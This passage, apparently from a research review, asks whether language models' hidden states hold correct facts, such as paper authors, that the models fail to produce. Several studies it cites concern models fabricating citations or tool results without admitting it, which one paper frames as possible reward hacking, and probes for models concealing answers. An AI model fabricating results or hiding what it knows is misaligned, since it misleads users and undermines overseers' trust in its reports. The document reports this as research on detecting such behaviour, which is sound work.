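The classifiers that got about 50% show that patterns in the wording were no help, but a hidden state could still record that a name is real, even if the probe never saw that name in training. The Volvo example is evidence against this explanation, since the probe ranked BMW below Volvo Buses even though BMW is better known, but it is only one example.

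One way to measure g(a) is to remove the question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) did this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using a logic task in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to judge whether a conclusion follows from some premises. A probe had an AUC of 0.962 when the model read both the premises and the conclusion, and 0.817 when it read only the conclusion, so much of the probe's success came from the conclusion's wording. When a false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The probe therefore also detected a judgment that depended on the premises.

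For authors, a similar control would take each question's wrong candidates from the right answers to other questions. If every candidate for a novel is a real novelist with a Wikidata entry, a probe that detects only whether a name belongs to a real novelist would do no better than chance.

Removing a fact from a model is another kind of control, because the candidate names stay as plausible as before. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) gave eight models questions with candidate answers and read from their hidden states which candidate they recognised. Balanced accuracy was 0.70 to 0.87 for facts the models knew and 0.28 to 0.40 for facts they didn't, compared with 0.25 for guessing. When a model was trained to forget a fact, recognition dropped to the level for facts it had never known. This suggests that hidden states can reveal specific knowledge and not just which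 names are plausible. However, the test mainly concerns models that conceal an answer they could give, which differs from failing to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

### Where the candidates come from

The answer probability is at a disadvantage here because most of the wrong candidates were answers the model had generated, which it did because they were fairly likely. In more than half of the questions, the only right answer was one the model had never generated, so the answer probability will rank it near the bottom almost by definition. Adding the right answers never raised the average K* for this score, and lowered it in seven of the twelve combinations of model and relation.

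The headline 40% gap is between the probe and the model's own judgment, so this bias doesn't explain it. That judgment doesn't depend directly on how likely the model is to write an answer, though a model may tend to approve answers it would have written itself.

Using the model's own answers as the wrong options also makes good guessing a less likely explanation for a probe's success than it was in the multiple-choice test of author lists, where the wrong names came at random from the whole field. If a title suggests a Hungarian novelist from the 1930s, the model's wrong answers will probably include several others like that, and a probe can't rank the right author above them by using the same cues from the title.

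But many of the 245 or so wrong answers to a question will be far-fetched, and K gives ranking the right answer above one of these the same weight as ranking it above the answer that the model actually gives. If a probe ranked the right answer above 240 weak candidates but below the five strongest, K would still be 0.98, while K* would be 0. K* is therefore the better measure of whether the model could have corrected its own answer.

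When the probe ranks the right author first, the information behind that ranking has to come from the model, even though the right author was supplied among the candidates. The candidates aren't labeled as right or wrong, and the probe did not learn the fact in training. The need for a list of candidates is a stronger objection to using the method in practice, because someone who needs a reference doesn't have a list that is sure to include the right author.

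### Information already in the output probabilities

Villuri and colleagues dispute how much of this knowledge is hidden. When their smallest model judged 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, it answered "yes" every time. Yet "yes" generally had a larger lead over "no" for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. Ranking the conclusions by this lead gave an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for a probe on the hidden states. The model's bias towards "yes" had hidden most of the information, and requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

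Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This is a fair criticism of studies that compare a probe only with a model's final answers. It applies less well to Gekhman and colleagues, whose score for the model's own judgment also uses output probabilities. A bias towards "correct" wouldn't lower K, because K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe's K was still higher, by 57% for Gemma and 48% for Mistral.

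The comparison may still have favored the probe. Gekhman and colleagues asked the models to reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, but Villuri and colleagues found that a model that judges well when answering in words can do badly when answering in letters. In one version of their prompt, where "B" meant that a conclusion followed, a model with 4 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.03, ranking nearly every pair backwards. A different prompt might therefore have improved the external scores and narrowed the gap.

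Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because they tried only one kind of internal score, and a better one might find more knowledge. But they also tried only three external scores, while their definition covers all possible external scores. A better external score would reduce the gap, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

The apparent advantage of hidden states depends heavily on what they are compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that a simple score from hidden states chose right answers up to 32 percentage points more often than answer probability did on tests of factual knowledge. They have since renamed the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the original result is not good evidence for hidden knowledge. Their main comparison was with answer probability, which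 never did as well as the model's own judgment in the study by Gekhman and colleagues.

Villuri and colleagues raise another problem with probes on longer text. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe on the hidden states, because the models often failed by writing fragments. This problem is probably smaller for short factual answers, since a wrong author's name is usually as complete as the right one.

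### Larger models

Hidden knowledge found in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters might disappear in larger ones. Gekhman and colleagues ran a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, with 200 answers per question instead of 1,000. The probe again beat every external score on all four relations. The average gap was 12.5%, close to the 14% for Llama, which has a quarter as many parameters. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size alone.

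Villuri and colleagues compared models from one family on a logic task, and there the gap did shrink with size. The probe's AUC exceeded that of the output probabilities by 0.076 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 in the one with 8 billion. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because the larger model's output probabilities already had an AUC of 0.980, so the probe could have added at most 0.020. Models are far from that ceiling when they name who wrote an obscure work. The logic task also did not test stored facts, because the prompt contained everything the models needed.

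The best evidence about much larger models comes from their answers. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of the tested facts but still failed on more than a quarter of them when asked to recall them. So size does not seem to remove the gap between storing a fact and producing it. These results don't show whether the models' hidden states rank answers better than the models' own judgments do, and outside researchers can't test that without access to the hidden states.

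### From book authors to author lists

The author questions had the form "Who is the author of [X]?", which is also how a researcher would test a model on a paper. The result is the closest evidence here that a model can encode the right author while naming the wrong one. But most papers differ from the works in those questions in ways that affect both the measure and the likely result.

The facts that Gekhman and colleagues chose have a single answer, while most papers have several authors. K could be adapted by scoring each name separately. Suppose a paper has three authors and the model has suggested ten wrong names, which makes 30 pairs of one right and one wrong name. If the probe ranks the first author above all ten wrong names but the other two authors below them, K is 10/30 and K* is 0. This scoring would distinguish a model that remembers the first author from one that remembers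 nobody.

Scoring whole author lists would be harder. The hidden state at the end of a ten-name list would have to reflect an error in any one of the names, and these experiments don't show that it does. The wrong lists would also have to be coherent teams, or the probe could score the right list higher just because its names belong together. Zhong and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their multiple-choice test.

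If a model never produces the right answer in many attempts, that is also weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge when the answer is a list. If a single author's name never appears in 1,000 attempts, its probability is almost certainly below half a percent. But suppose a model gives each correct name in a ten-author list a probability of 0.5, given the correct names before it. The whole list then has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and 1,000 attempts would miss it about 38% of the time. The model would still have stored a good deal about every author, and anyone could see this from its ordinary output without a probe.

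Obscurity is probably the most important difference. The works in the study were notable enough to have a Wikidata entry, yet the probe found complete hidden knowledge in only about one in six of the questions that the models never got right. A model may have seen a typical paper's author list once or not at all, so hidden knowledge of authors could well be rarer for such papers, though nobody can calculate how rare from these results.

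For fabricated references, which have no true authors, there are no right-wrong pairs to rank and K has no value.

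## What do internal states show when a reference is false?

Even when a model's hidden states don't identify the right authors, they may contain evidence that the reference could be false, such as signs that the model is unfamiliar with the paper or has just made up what it wrote.

### Familiarity before the first name

Zhong and colleagues looked for a familiarity signal in two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, because they had no access to the hidden states of the models in their main recall test. They gave both models the same 9,108 titles and years and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any names. They then compressed each state to 100 numbers and fitted a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the paper's citation count. Each paper's prediction came from a regression fitted to other papers.

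The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

| Information used to predict citations | Qwen3-32B | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Field, year, number of authors, title length | 0.039 | 0.039 |
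| Text of the title | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Hidden state | 0.615 | 0.585 |
| Hidden state, minus what the title text explains | 0.520 | 0.483 |
| Hidden state, with citation counts shuffled | −0.003 | −0.002 |

The signal was almost as strong within single disciplines, so the regression's result didn't come only from biologists citing more than mathematicians. The signal was weak at the last token of the answer, after the model had written its list of names.

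Zhong and colleagues conclude that the title alone doesn't contain this information and that the models have probably learned about the particular papers. They may be right, but the fourth row of the table shows only that their own analysis could not recover the information from the titles. That analysis used word frequencies and a general-purpose measure of sentence meaning. A model with 32 billion parameters has learned far more about which topics and methods became popular, so it could predict better from the same title. Testing a model on papers published after its training would distinguish the two explanations, because it could use only their titles, but the dataset ends in 2019.

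The R² values would also be lower for an ordinary sample of papers, because Zhong and colleagues deliberately included many highly cited papers, and citation counts are easier to predict when they vary a lot. Qwen3-32B's hidden states separated the most-cited quarter of the sample from the least-cited quarter with an AUC of 0.975, but the AUC for separating uncited papers from the rest was 0.833.

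Qwen3-32B and Mistral evidently encoded which papers were well known, yet they got most of the authors wrong even for those papers. Zhong and colleagues sorted the papers by predicted citations into ten equal groups. The papers in Qwen3-32B's top group averaged 2,394 citations, but the mean error in their author lists was still 0.843, compared with 0.994 in the bottom group. Mistral's top group had an error of 0.879.

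### Familiarity and the errors

Zhong and colleagues also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between citations and errors the familiarity signal explains. They compared the total drop in error between papers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of citations with the drop that remains when the familiarity signal is held constant. If the total drop were 0.09 and the remaining drop 0.03, the signal would account for 0.06 of the 0.09, or 67%.

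The actual estimate was 67.3% for Qwen3-32B (95% confidence interval 57.3% to 76.7%) and 51.9% for Mistral (43.3% to 61.0%).

These percentages don't show that the signal affects what the model writes. A paper that appeared often in training may produce both a stronger familiarity signal and a better memory of its authors. Citations are only a rough measure of how often a paper appeared, and the hidden state may be a better one. In that case the signal would account for much of the link even if the model never used it.

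### Pushing against the signal

To look for a causal effect, Zhong and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. They took the average state for papers whose authors the model had named correctly and subtracted the average for papers it had got wrong, which gave a direction from failure towards success. While the model answered questions about 50 papers it normally got right, they pushed its hidden state the opposite way, towards failure, by twice the length of that difference. They repeated the test with five random directions of the same length and with the direction from the citation regression.

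| Push | Error, Qwen3-32B | Error, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 36% |
| Five random directions | 30–48% | 48–52% |
| Against the citation direction | 58% | 64% |
| Against the success direction | 70% | 82% |

Pushing against the success direction raised Qwen3-32B's error by 60 percentage points, but a random push could raise it by 38. The difference is 11 papers out of 50. For the citation direction, which is the better test of familiarity, the difference is only five papers. The comparison also uses only five random directions, and a sixth would have a one-in-six chance of raising the error more than any of them. The same pattern appeared in both models, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

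Zhong and colleagues steered the models towards the success direction on papers that the models had got wrong, but this did not produce the right authors. The researchers therefore don't claim that steering can repair these errors, or that the direction is the mechanism that causes them.

This asymmetry is evidence against the simple account that the weights held the authors' names intact and the model failed to give them only because the paper seemed unfamiliar. If that account were right, a push towards familiarity should have recovered at least some of the names. But the names could still have been there if retrieval depends on something else or needs a push at a different layer. Disrupting a model is also generally easier than improving it, so some asymmetry would be likely whatever the weights contained.

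A more informative test would use papers whose authors the model can pick out from several plausible teams but can't name without help. Picking them out is independent evidence that the model has stored the authors. If steering failed on these papers too, it would be clearer that the problem was the retrieval method rather than missing knowledge.

### Circuits for familiar names

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the Karpathy example, suggests why greater familiarity might produce more answers without making them more accurate. The model's default refusal gives way when features for familiar names and known answers become active. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that the researchers could link to a concept.)

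When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name and declined to answer. It did answer the question for Michael Jordan. When they artificially activated the features for known answers during the Batkin question, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. They found the same pattern when they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The model at first declined to name one, but it made one up when they activated the same features.

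These features therefore seem to control whether the model answers, while the content of the answer comes from elsewhere. *Do I Know This Entity?* used a sparse autoencoder to find similar signals for athletes and films. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

This account fits the failure to restore lost authors, but it doesn't fully explain the other half of the steering test. The prompt in that test did not allow the models to decline, so lower familiarity could not have led to more refusals. Either familiarity also affects which names a model retrieves, or the steering damaged other parts of the process.

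The account of the circuits is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan. Many interventions also had to be much stronger than the model's natural activity to have an interesting effect, which the researchers take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Signs of error in a finished reference

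Other experiments use hidden states from references that have already been written. Chen and colleagues took references that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written, put tags around each field and fed the text back into the model. They trained a separate probe for each field at each layer, so a probe for author errors used only the hidden states of the author names. The training and test references came from different topics.

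The author probe did best, with an AUC of 0.935 at layer 46. The title probe peaked at 0.888 in the last layer, and the year probe peaked at 0.830 in layer 2. The DOI and venue probes stayed near 0.88 and 0.82 across all layers.

These results show that the hidden states contain information about errors once the reference has been written, but not that the model had settled on the wrong authors beforehand. It might have picked a wrong first name partly by chance, and its hidden states might then have reflected the poor fit between name and title. The familiarity signal is present before the first name, but it concerns the paper rather than any particular error.

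Some of what the probes detected may be superficial. A model has done very little processing by layer 2, so the year probe could be relying on the date itself, for instance if the model makes more mistakes with recent years. The author probe's AUC was already 0.892 at its lowest point, in layer 8, and rose by only about 0.04 in later layers. A classifier trained on the text of the author field would show how much of the result depends on details such as the number of names. Naser's classifier reached 0.876 on whole references using text features alone, though on different data.

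Splitting the training and test sets by topic may also have left some papers in both. The 50 topics include "Representation learning and self-supervised learning" and "Self-supervised learning for vision", and the model could easily have cited the same famous paper under both. If one topic was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could have learned that paper's authors from its training examples.

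Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, found a similar signal in Tülu-3-8B, a small open model. The model wrote 4,587 citations while answering questions about law, medicine and science, and 2,363 of them were fabricated. Naboulsi averaged the hidden states over each citation's tokens and trained a probe on about half of the citations. The probe had an AUC of 0.886 on citations from other questions. Besides invented works, the fabricated group included some real titles with a different paper's authors.

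The probe might have been detecting hard questions, on which the model fabricates more. Naboulsi therefore measured how readily the base version of the model cited anything in response to each question. This measure barely predicted fabrication, with an AUC of 0.504 alone and 0.522 when Naboulsi estimated it from the hidden states. But it could take only five values, and it describes the question rather than the work cited. Since models mostly recall famous works, the real citations were probably to better-known publications, and a probe could have done well by detecting familiarity.

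Naboulsi concludes only that the hidden states contain a signal correlated with fabrication, not that the model knows a citation is fake. The experiment used a compressed copy of the model because the planned test on a version with 70 billion parameters was too expensive.

Zhong and colleagues tried to classify individual names as correct or wrong from the hidden state at the end of each name the model had written. The AUC was 0.814 for Qwen3-32B and 0.818 for Mistral. The classifier would be less useful in practice than it seems, because only 1,286 of Qwen3-32B's 48,012 names were correct. A simpler classifier on the same hidden states had a balanced accuracy of 0.760. If it accepted 76% of the correct names and 24% of the wrong ones, it would keep about 980 correct names and 11,200 wrong ones, raising the share of correct names from 2.7% to only 8%. Most of the correct names probably belong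 to famous papers, so this classifier too may partly detect fame.

### No general signal of falsehood

If models had a single internal signal for false statements, a probe trained on one kind of falsehood should work on others. Naboulsi tested this by training a probe on 4,026 true and false statements drawn from science questions and common misconceptions. The probe had an AUC of 0.947 on similar statements it had not seen, but 0.434 on the citations. That is no better than guessing, since probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored from 0.398 to 0.625. No layer gave an AUC above 0.528 on the citations.

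Chen and colleagues found the same thing within references. Each of their probes had an AUC between 0.812 and 0.922 on its own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. They conclude that the model represents errors in different fields separately.

Another explanation is that the probes relied on cues peculiar to each field. A probe that has learned to detect odd combinations of surnames won't work on years, even if the model also has a general signal shared by the author and year fields. Training one probe on all the fields together would be a better test for such a signal. The separation also varies between models, since the probes transferred noticeably better between fields when Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B.

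A general-purpose lie detector may miss fabricated references entirely, so anyone who wants to detect them from hidden states should train on references, and probably on each field separately.

### Switching neurons off

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by changing individual neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer. For each neuron they calculated the size of its contribution relative to the layer's whole output:

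contribution = |activation| × (length of the neuron's output weights) / (length of the layer's output)

They then looked for neurons whose contribution was larger when a field was wrong. To guard against chance findings, they repeated the search on 20 random subsamples of the data and kept only the neurons they found more than 60% of the time. Of about 1.77 million neurons, this left 224 for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

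They had the model write new references with these neurons switched off or amplified fourfold. As a control, they switched off the same number of random neurons.

| Field | Correct, unchanged model | Field's neurons off | Random neurons off | Field's neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
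| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons improved titles and authors by about six percentage points each, left DOIs almost unchanged, and made years and venues worse. Each condition included only about 100 references, so a six-point gain is about six references and could easily be chance. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

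Title accuracy fell by 16 points in the random control, which is puzzling because at most 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons were switched off. Perhaps even a tiny change leads the model to list different papers, and accuracy varies a lot from one list to the next. If so, the same variation could also explain the gains.

Changing the neurons for one field also affected other fields. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Amplifying the title neurons reduced author accuracy to zero, which looks like a general breakdown. Chen and colleagues treat the damage from amplification as their clearest evidence that these neurons cause errors, but their random control only switched neurons off, so it doesn't show what amplifying random neurons fourfold would do.

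Even a reliable gain would not necessarily mean that the model had recovered stored authors. It chose new papers each time, so it may have got more authors right by citing better-known work. Giving it the same titles before and after the change and asking who wrote them would show whether any particular author list had gone from wrong to right.

### False answers built on real associations

A familiarity signal is least useful when the model has learned a lot about the subject but still gives the wrong answer. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may say he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* attributes such errors to much the same internal process that produces true answers, and concludes that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

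The paper tested this with 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To find out how much an answer depended on the person in the question, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the model gives its answer. They then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if its change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

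The best probe distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.93, but for associated errors this fell to 0.69. Comparing five sampled answers to the same question also worked less well for associated errors, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors. After the model was trained to decline using unassociated errors, it declined to answer 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors.

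Associated errors were more common for well-known people. For the group whose Wikipedia pages had the fewest views, 1% of answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the group with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%.

The paper did not test references, but similar errors of both kinds probably occur in them. A list of made-up authors for an obscure paper resembles an unassociated error, and a probe has a good chance of detecting it. Attributing the ImageNet paper to Karpathy resembles an associated error, because the model has information about both the person and the paper and only the connection is wrong. Familiarity with both would make that reference look more reliable.

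The paper's claim about truth is harder to accept in full. The researchers classed errors as associated when they depended on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so some of the similarity between these errors and correct answers follows from the definition. The researchers acknowledge this and found similar results when they altered other parts of the computation. But an AUC of 0.69 is better than guessing, so the hidden states contain some information about whether an associated answer is true.

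Gekhman and colleagues found stronger evidence of such information when they compared rival answers to the same question. Their probe read the hidden state after the model had processed a proposed answer, while this paper's analysis concentrates on the point just before the model gives its own. Reading a candidate name may activate knowledge that played no part in the model's choice. If so, a probe could be poor at predicting an error in advance but still be good at choosing between a wrong author and the right one.

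### Hidden states translated into text

A probe can detect only the property it was trained to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) proposes a more open-ended method. One model describes a hidden state in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction. In principle, such a description could reveal that a reference is invented, or even name the right author, without a probe trained for either.

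Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came close to testing the first possibility. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as finding a citation, that it could not complete because a tool it needed was broken, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its hidden states in these cases suggested that it was being untruthful, with phrases such as "mock license records". However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of their method.

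The task also differs from recalling references in that the failed tool was part of the conversation, so Qwen had direct evidence that it had no real result to report. A model that writes references from memory has no comparable evidence.

To test for latent knowledge, they gave Qwen3-8B passages of text and asked it to judge the writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. With nearly all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the passage itself. Its hidden states evidently contained information that it did not use when answering directly. But this was information the model had inferred from the passage, not a fact stored in its weights. The result also may not apply to stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

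The descriptions contain many errors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an evaluation in which nearly every description included a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. It also cites an early version of the method, by Chalnev, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick the right hidden state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes still classified the same hidden states more accurately. A description can therefore identify a hidden state but describe its contents poorly.

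Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by rewarding true ones near the end of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

References raise a further difficulty, because the describing model could name the right author of a paper without getting the name from the hidden state. It might work the name out from the topic or remember it independently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that both parts of the system first train on Claude's summaries of the text that came before each hidden state. The describing model therefore learns early on to write plausible accounts of a text. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, it also started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, the model under study. Researchers could check where the name came from by giving the describing model the title without the hidden state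 and seeing whether it still produced the name.

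## Why might a stored fact fail to reach the output?

A model can rank the right author above hundreds of wrong ones and still never write that author's name. This may happen because of how training stores the fact or how the model chooses between competing answers. A simpler explanation for fabricated references is that training rewards models for answering even when they haven't stored the relevant fact.

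### Memorised text and usable facts

A model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. They wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, giving the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small models on these biographies alone, taught them to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half.

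The models could continue the biographies with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but they answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. Larger models and up to 1,350 passes through the text didn't solve the problem. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

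In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe on the hidden states predicted the employer only about 2% of the time until the text reached the word just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to about 100%. The model had learned which employer follows a particular sequence of birth date, city, university and major, but it had not linked the employer to the person. When the model was trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could read nearly all six facts as soon as the person's name appeared.

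An obscure paper may be like a person with one biography. Its reference appears a few times in much the same form, while textbooks, lectures and blog posts describe a famous paper in many different ways. A model might therefore give the right venue after reading an obscure paper's authors, year and title, but fail when it has only the title. Different citation styles help little, because APA, IEEE and Vancouver all put the authors before the title and the title before the venue. The authors should be easier to recall from the title if the model has seen the paper's first page, where they usually come straight after the title, as the birth date came after the name in the biographies.

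This problem is probably less severe in real models than in those in the experiment, because ordinary training text already contains many questions and answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%, even with one biography each. Accuracy for people with a single biography also improved when the training text included varied biographies of others. The wide coverage of famous papers could similarly help with obscure ones.

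### From title to authors and back

A fact learned in one direction may also be unavailable in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, but always in the same order. The largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time when the training sentences gave the description first, but never when they gave the person first. In the latter case, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a randomly chosen name from the same set.

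Real facts showed a similar but weaker pattern. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name celebrities' parents, and it succeeded 79% of the time. They then took the 1,573 parent-child pairs from its correct answers and asked it to name the child of each parent. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of them, even with ten attempts at each. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they could not inspect GPT-4's training data.

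The reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare, according to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They reduced it by training on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) traces part of the problem to the training objective. On one reversal test, GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text, got about 80% right, while Llama got 0%.

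The order in which a model reads a paper's title and authors depends on the source. A bibliography puts the authors first, so the question "Who wrote this paper?" reverses its order, but the paper's own first page puts the title first, as the question does. A paper with 500 citations appears in 500 bibliographies but has only one first page, though that page may have many copies. A paper with no citations appears in no bibliographies, and most of what a model reads about it will probably put the title first. The reversal curse is therefore a poor explanation for the near-total failure on the least-cited papers, and a better one for failures on papers that many others list but few discuss.

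A direct test would use the same papers to ask a model for the authors given the title, and for the title given the authors. The first question has one answer, but a researcher may have written hundreds of papers, so the second would have to include the full author list, the year and perhaps the venue. None of the experiments described so far made this comparison.

The reversal curse could also explain some of the gap between recall and recognition. In the multiple-choice tests by Calderon and colleagues, models that struggled to answer reversed questions could still pick out the right answer. That seems odd if they had learned the fact in only one direction. But a list of options puts the answer in front of the model, which can then use the link in the direction it learned. For a given title, probability theory says:

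P(authors | title) is proportional to P(title | authors) × P(authors)

A model trained on bibliographies may estimate P(title | authors) well for any author list it reads. But to name the authors unaided, it would have to find the right list among millions. GPT-4o might therefore have recognised a paper's authors by checking whether they would plausibly have written a paper with that title. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it on an open model by comparing the title's probability after the right author list with its probability after several wrong ones.

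### Facts that models store but don't recall

Both experiments with invented facts used artificial training, so they can't show how often access fails in ordinary models. Calderon and colleagues estimated that rate for Wikipedia facts, using the tests of encoding and recall described earlier. They also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Their figures for Gemini 3 Pro, answering without extended reasoning, imply the following breakdown.

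| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoded but not recalled | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Encoded and recalled | 59.8% | 84.2% |

For the less popular facts, failures of recall outnumbered failures of storage by about six to one. In small models, failures of storage are more common. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures of recall grew to as much as 40%.

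If the same held for references, the largest models would have the correct author list stored in most cases where they give a wrong one. But a fact from a little-read Wikipedia page is still much better known than a typical paper's author list, because Wikipedia is a standard source of training text and other sites copy it widely. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not apply outside Wikipedia. Their test for encoding also supplied about a hundred words of context, which may have helped a model infer some answers, although they tried to exclude facts that could be guessed.

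A similar test for references would give a model the text of a real paper up to a citation and check whether it completes the citation correctly. If it did so for cited papers whose authors it can't name from the title alone, the authors' names would be stored in a form that depends on context. The test would need passages from papers that were probably in the training data, and a control with papers published after training would show how much of a citation the model can infer from the context.

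### Errors on facts that a model can produce

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it has just answered correctly. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put trivia and search questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted an answer as known if the model gave it all six times they asked, and then asked the question again with a different prompt.

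The mildest prompt only asked for accurate answers, yet the models got wrong between 4.0% and 11.9% of the questions whose answers they knew, depending on the model and the set of questions. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The error rate rose to between 10.6% and 23.5% when the prompt began with three other questions answered incorrectly.

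That last result is relevant to reference lists because each reference a model writes becomes part of its input for the next. A few invented references may therefore make further inventions more likely. This could explain why Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply from the third reference onwards, but their own explanation, that the model runs out of papers it has memorised well, fits the finding equally well. Researchers could test the two explanations by starting a list with either true or false references and comparing what the model writes next.

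In the follow-up *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) added more natural prompts and again found errors on 3% to 14% of known answers. They also tried to correct errors by steering the models' hidden states towards those recorded with factual answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known answers, compared with 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had got wrong every time. They take the difference to confirm that the models had stored the known answers. However, a model is already close to the right answer on a question it has recently answered correctly six times, so almost any disturbance might help more there. Steering also adds no facts, so the 5% to 7% suggests either lucky guesses or knowledge that six attempts had failed to reveal.

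Having fewer examples to follow may also have caused some of the errors. The first test gave each model three example questions with answers, but most of the altered prompts gave only one.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) turns this idea into a general test. After a wrong answer, researchers ask the question again in equivalent wordings. The knowledge counts as accessible if any version produces the right answer, and as absent or inaccessible otherwise. When the question is who wrote a paper, this rule could count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing a well-known author from the title, it will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A fair version would compare that success rate with the rate for papers the model can't have seen.

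Rewording probably changes individual answers more than overall accuracy. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of each question across 13 models and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. A new wording may therefore recover some answers and lose about as many others.

### Competition between answers

A model can also fail to output a correct answer because it divides the probability among several ways of writing it. Suppose a model gives "Geoffrey Hinton" a probability of 0.20, "G. E. Hinton" 0.15 and "Hinton" 0.10, while "Yann LeCun" gets 0.30. Hinton's total of 0.45 is higher than LeCun's 0.30, but a model that always picks the most likely next token will start with "Yann".

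*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) measured this in Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters by adding up the probabilities of all the ways of expressing the right answer as each model began to reply. In the instruction-tuned versions, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers occurred even though the right answer already had substantial probability. When the models answered correctly with a similar total probability, it was concentrated on one wording. These failures made up a larger share of errors in larger models, but were not necessarily more frequent, since larger models usually make fewer errors overall.

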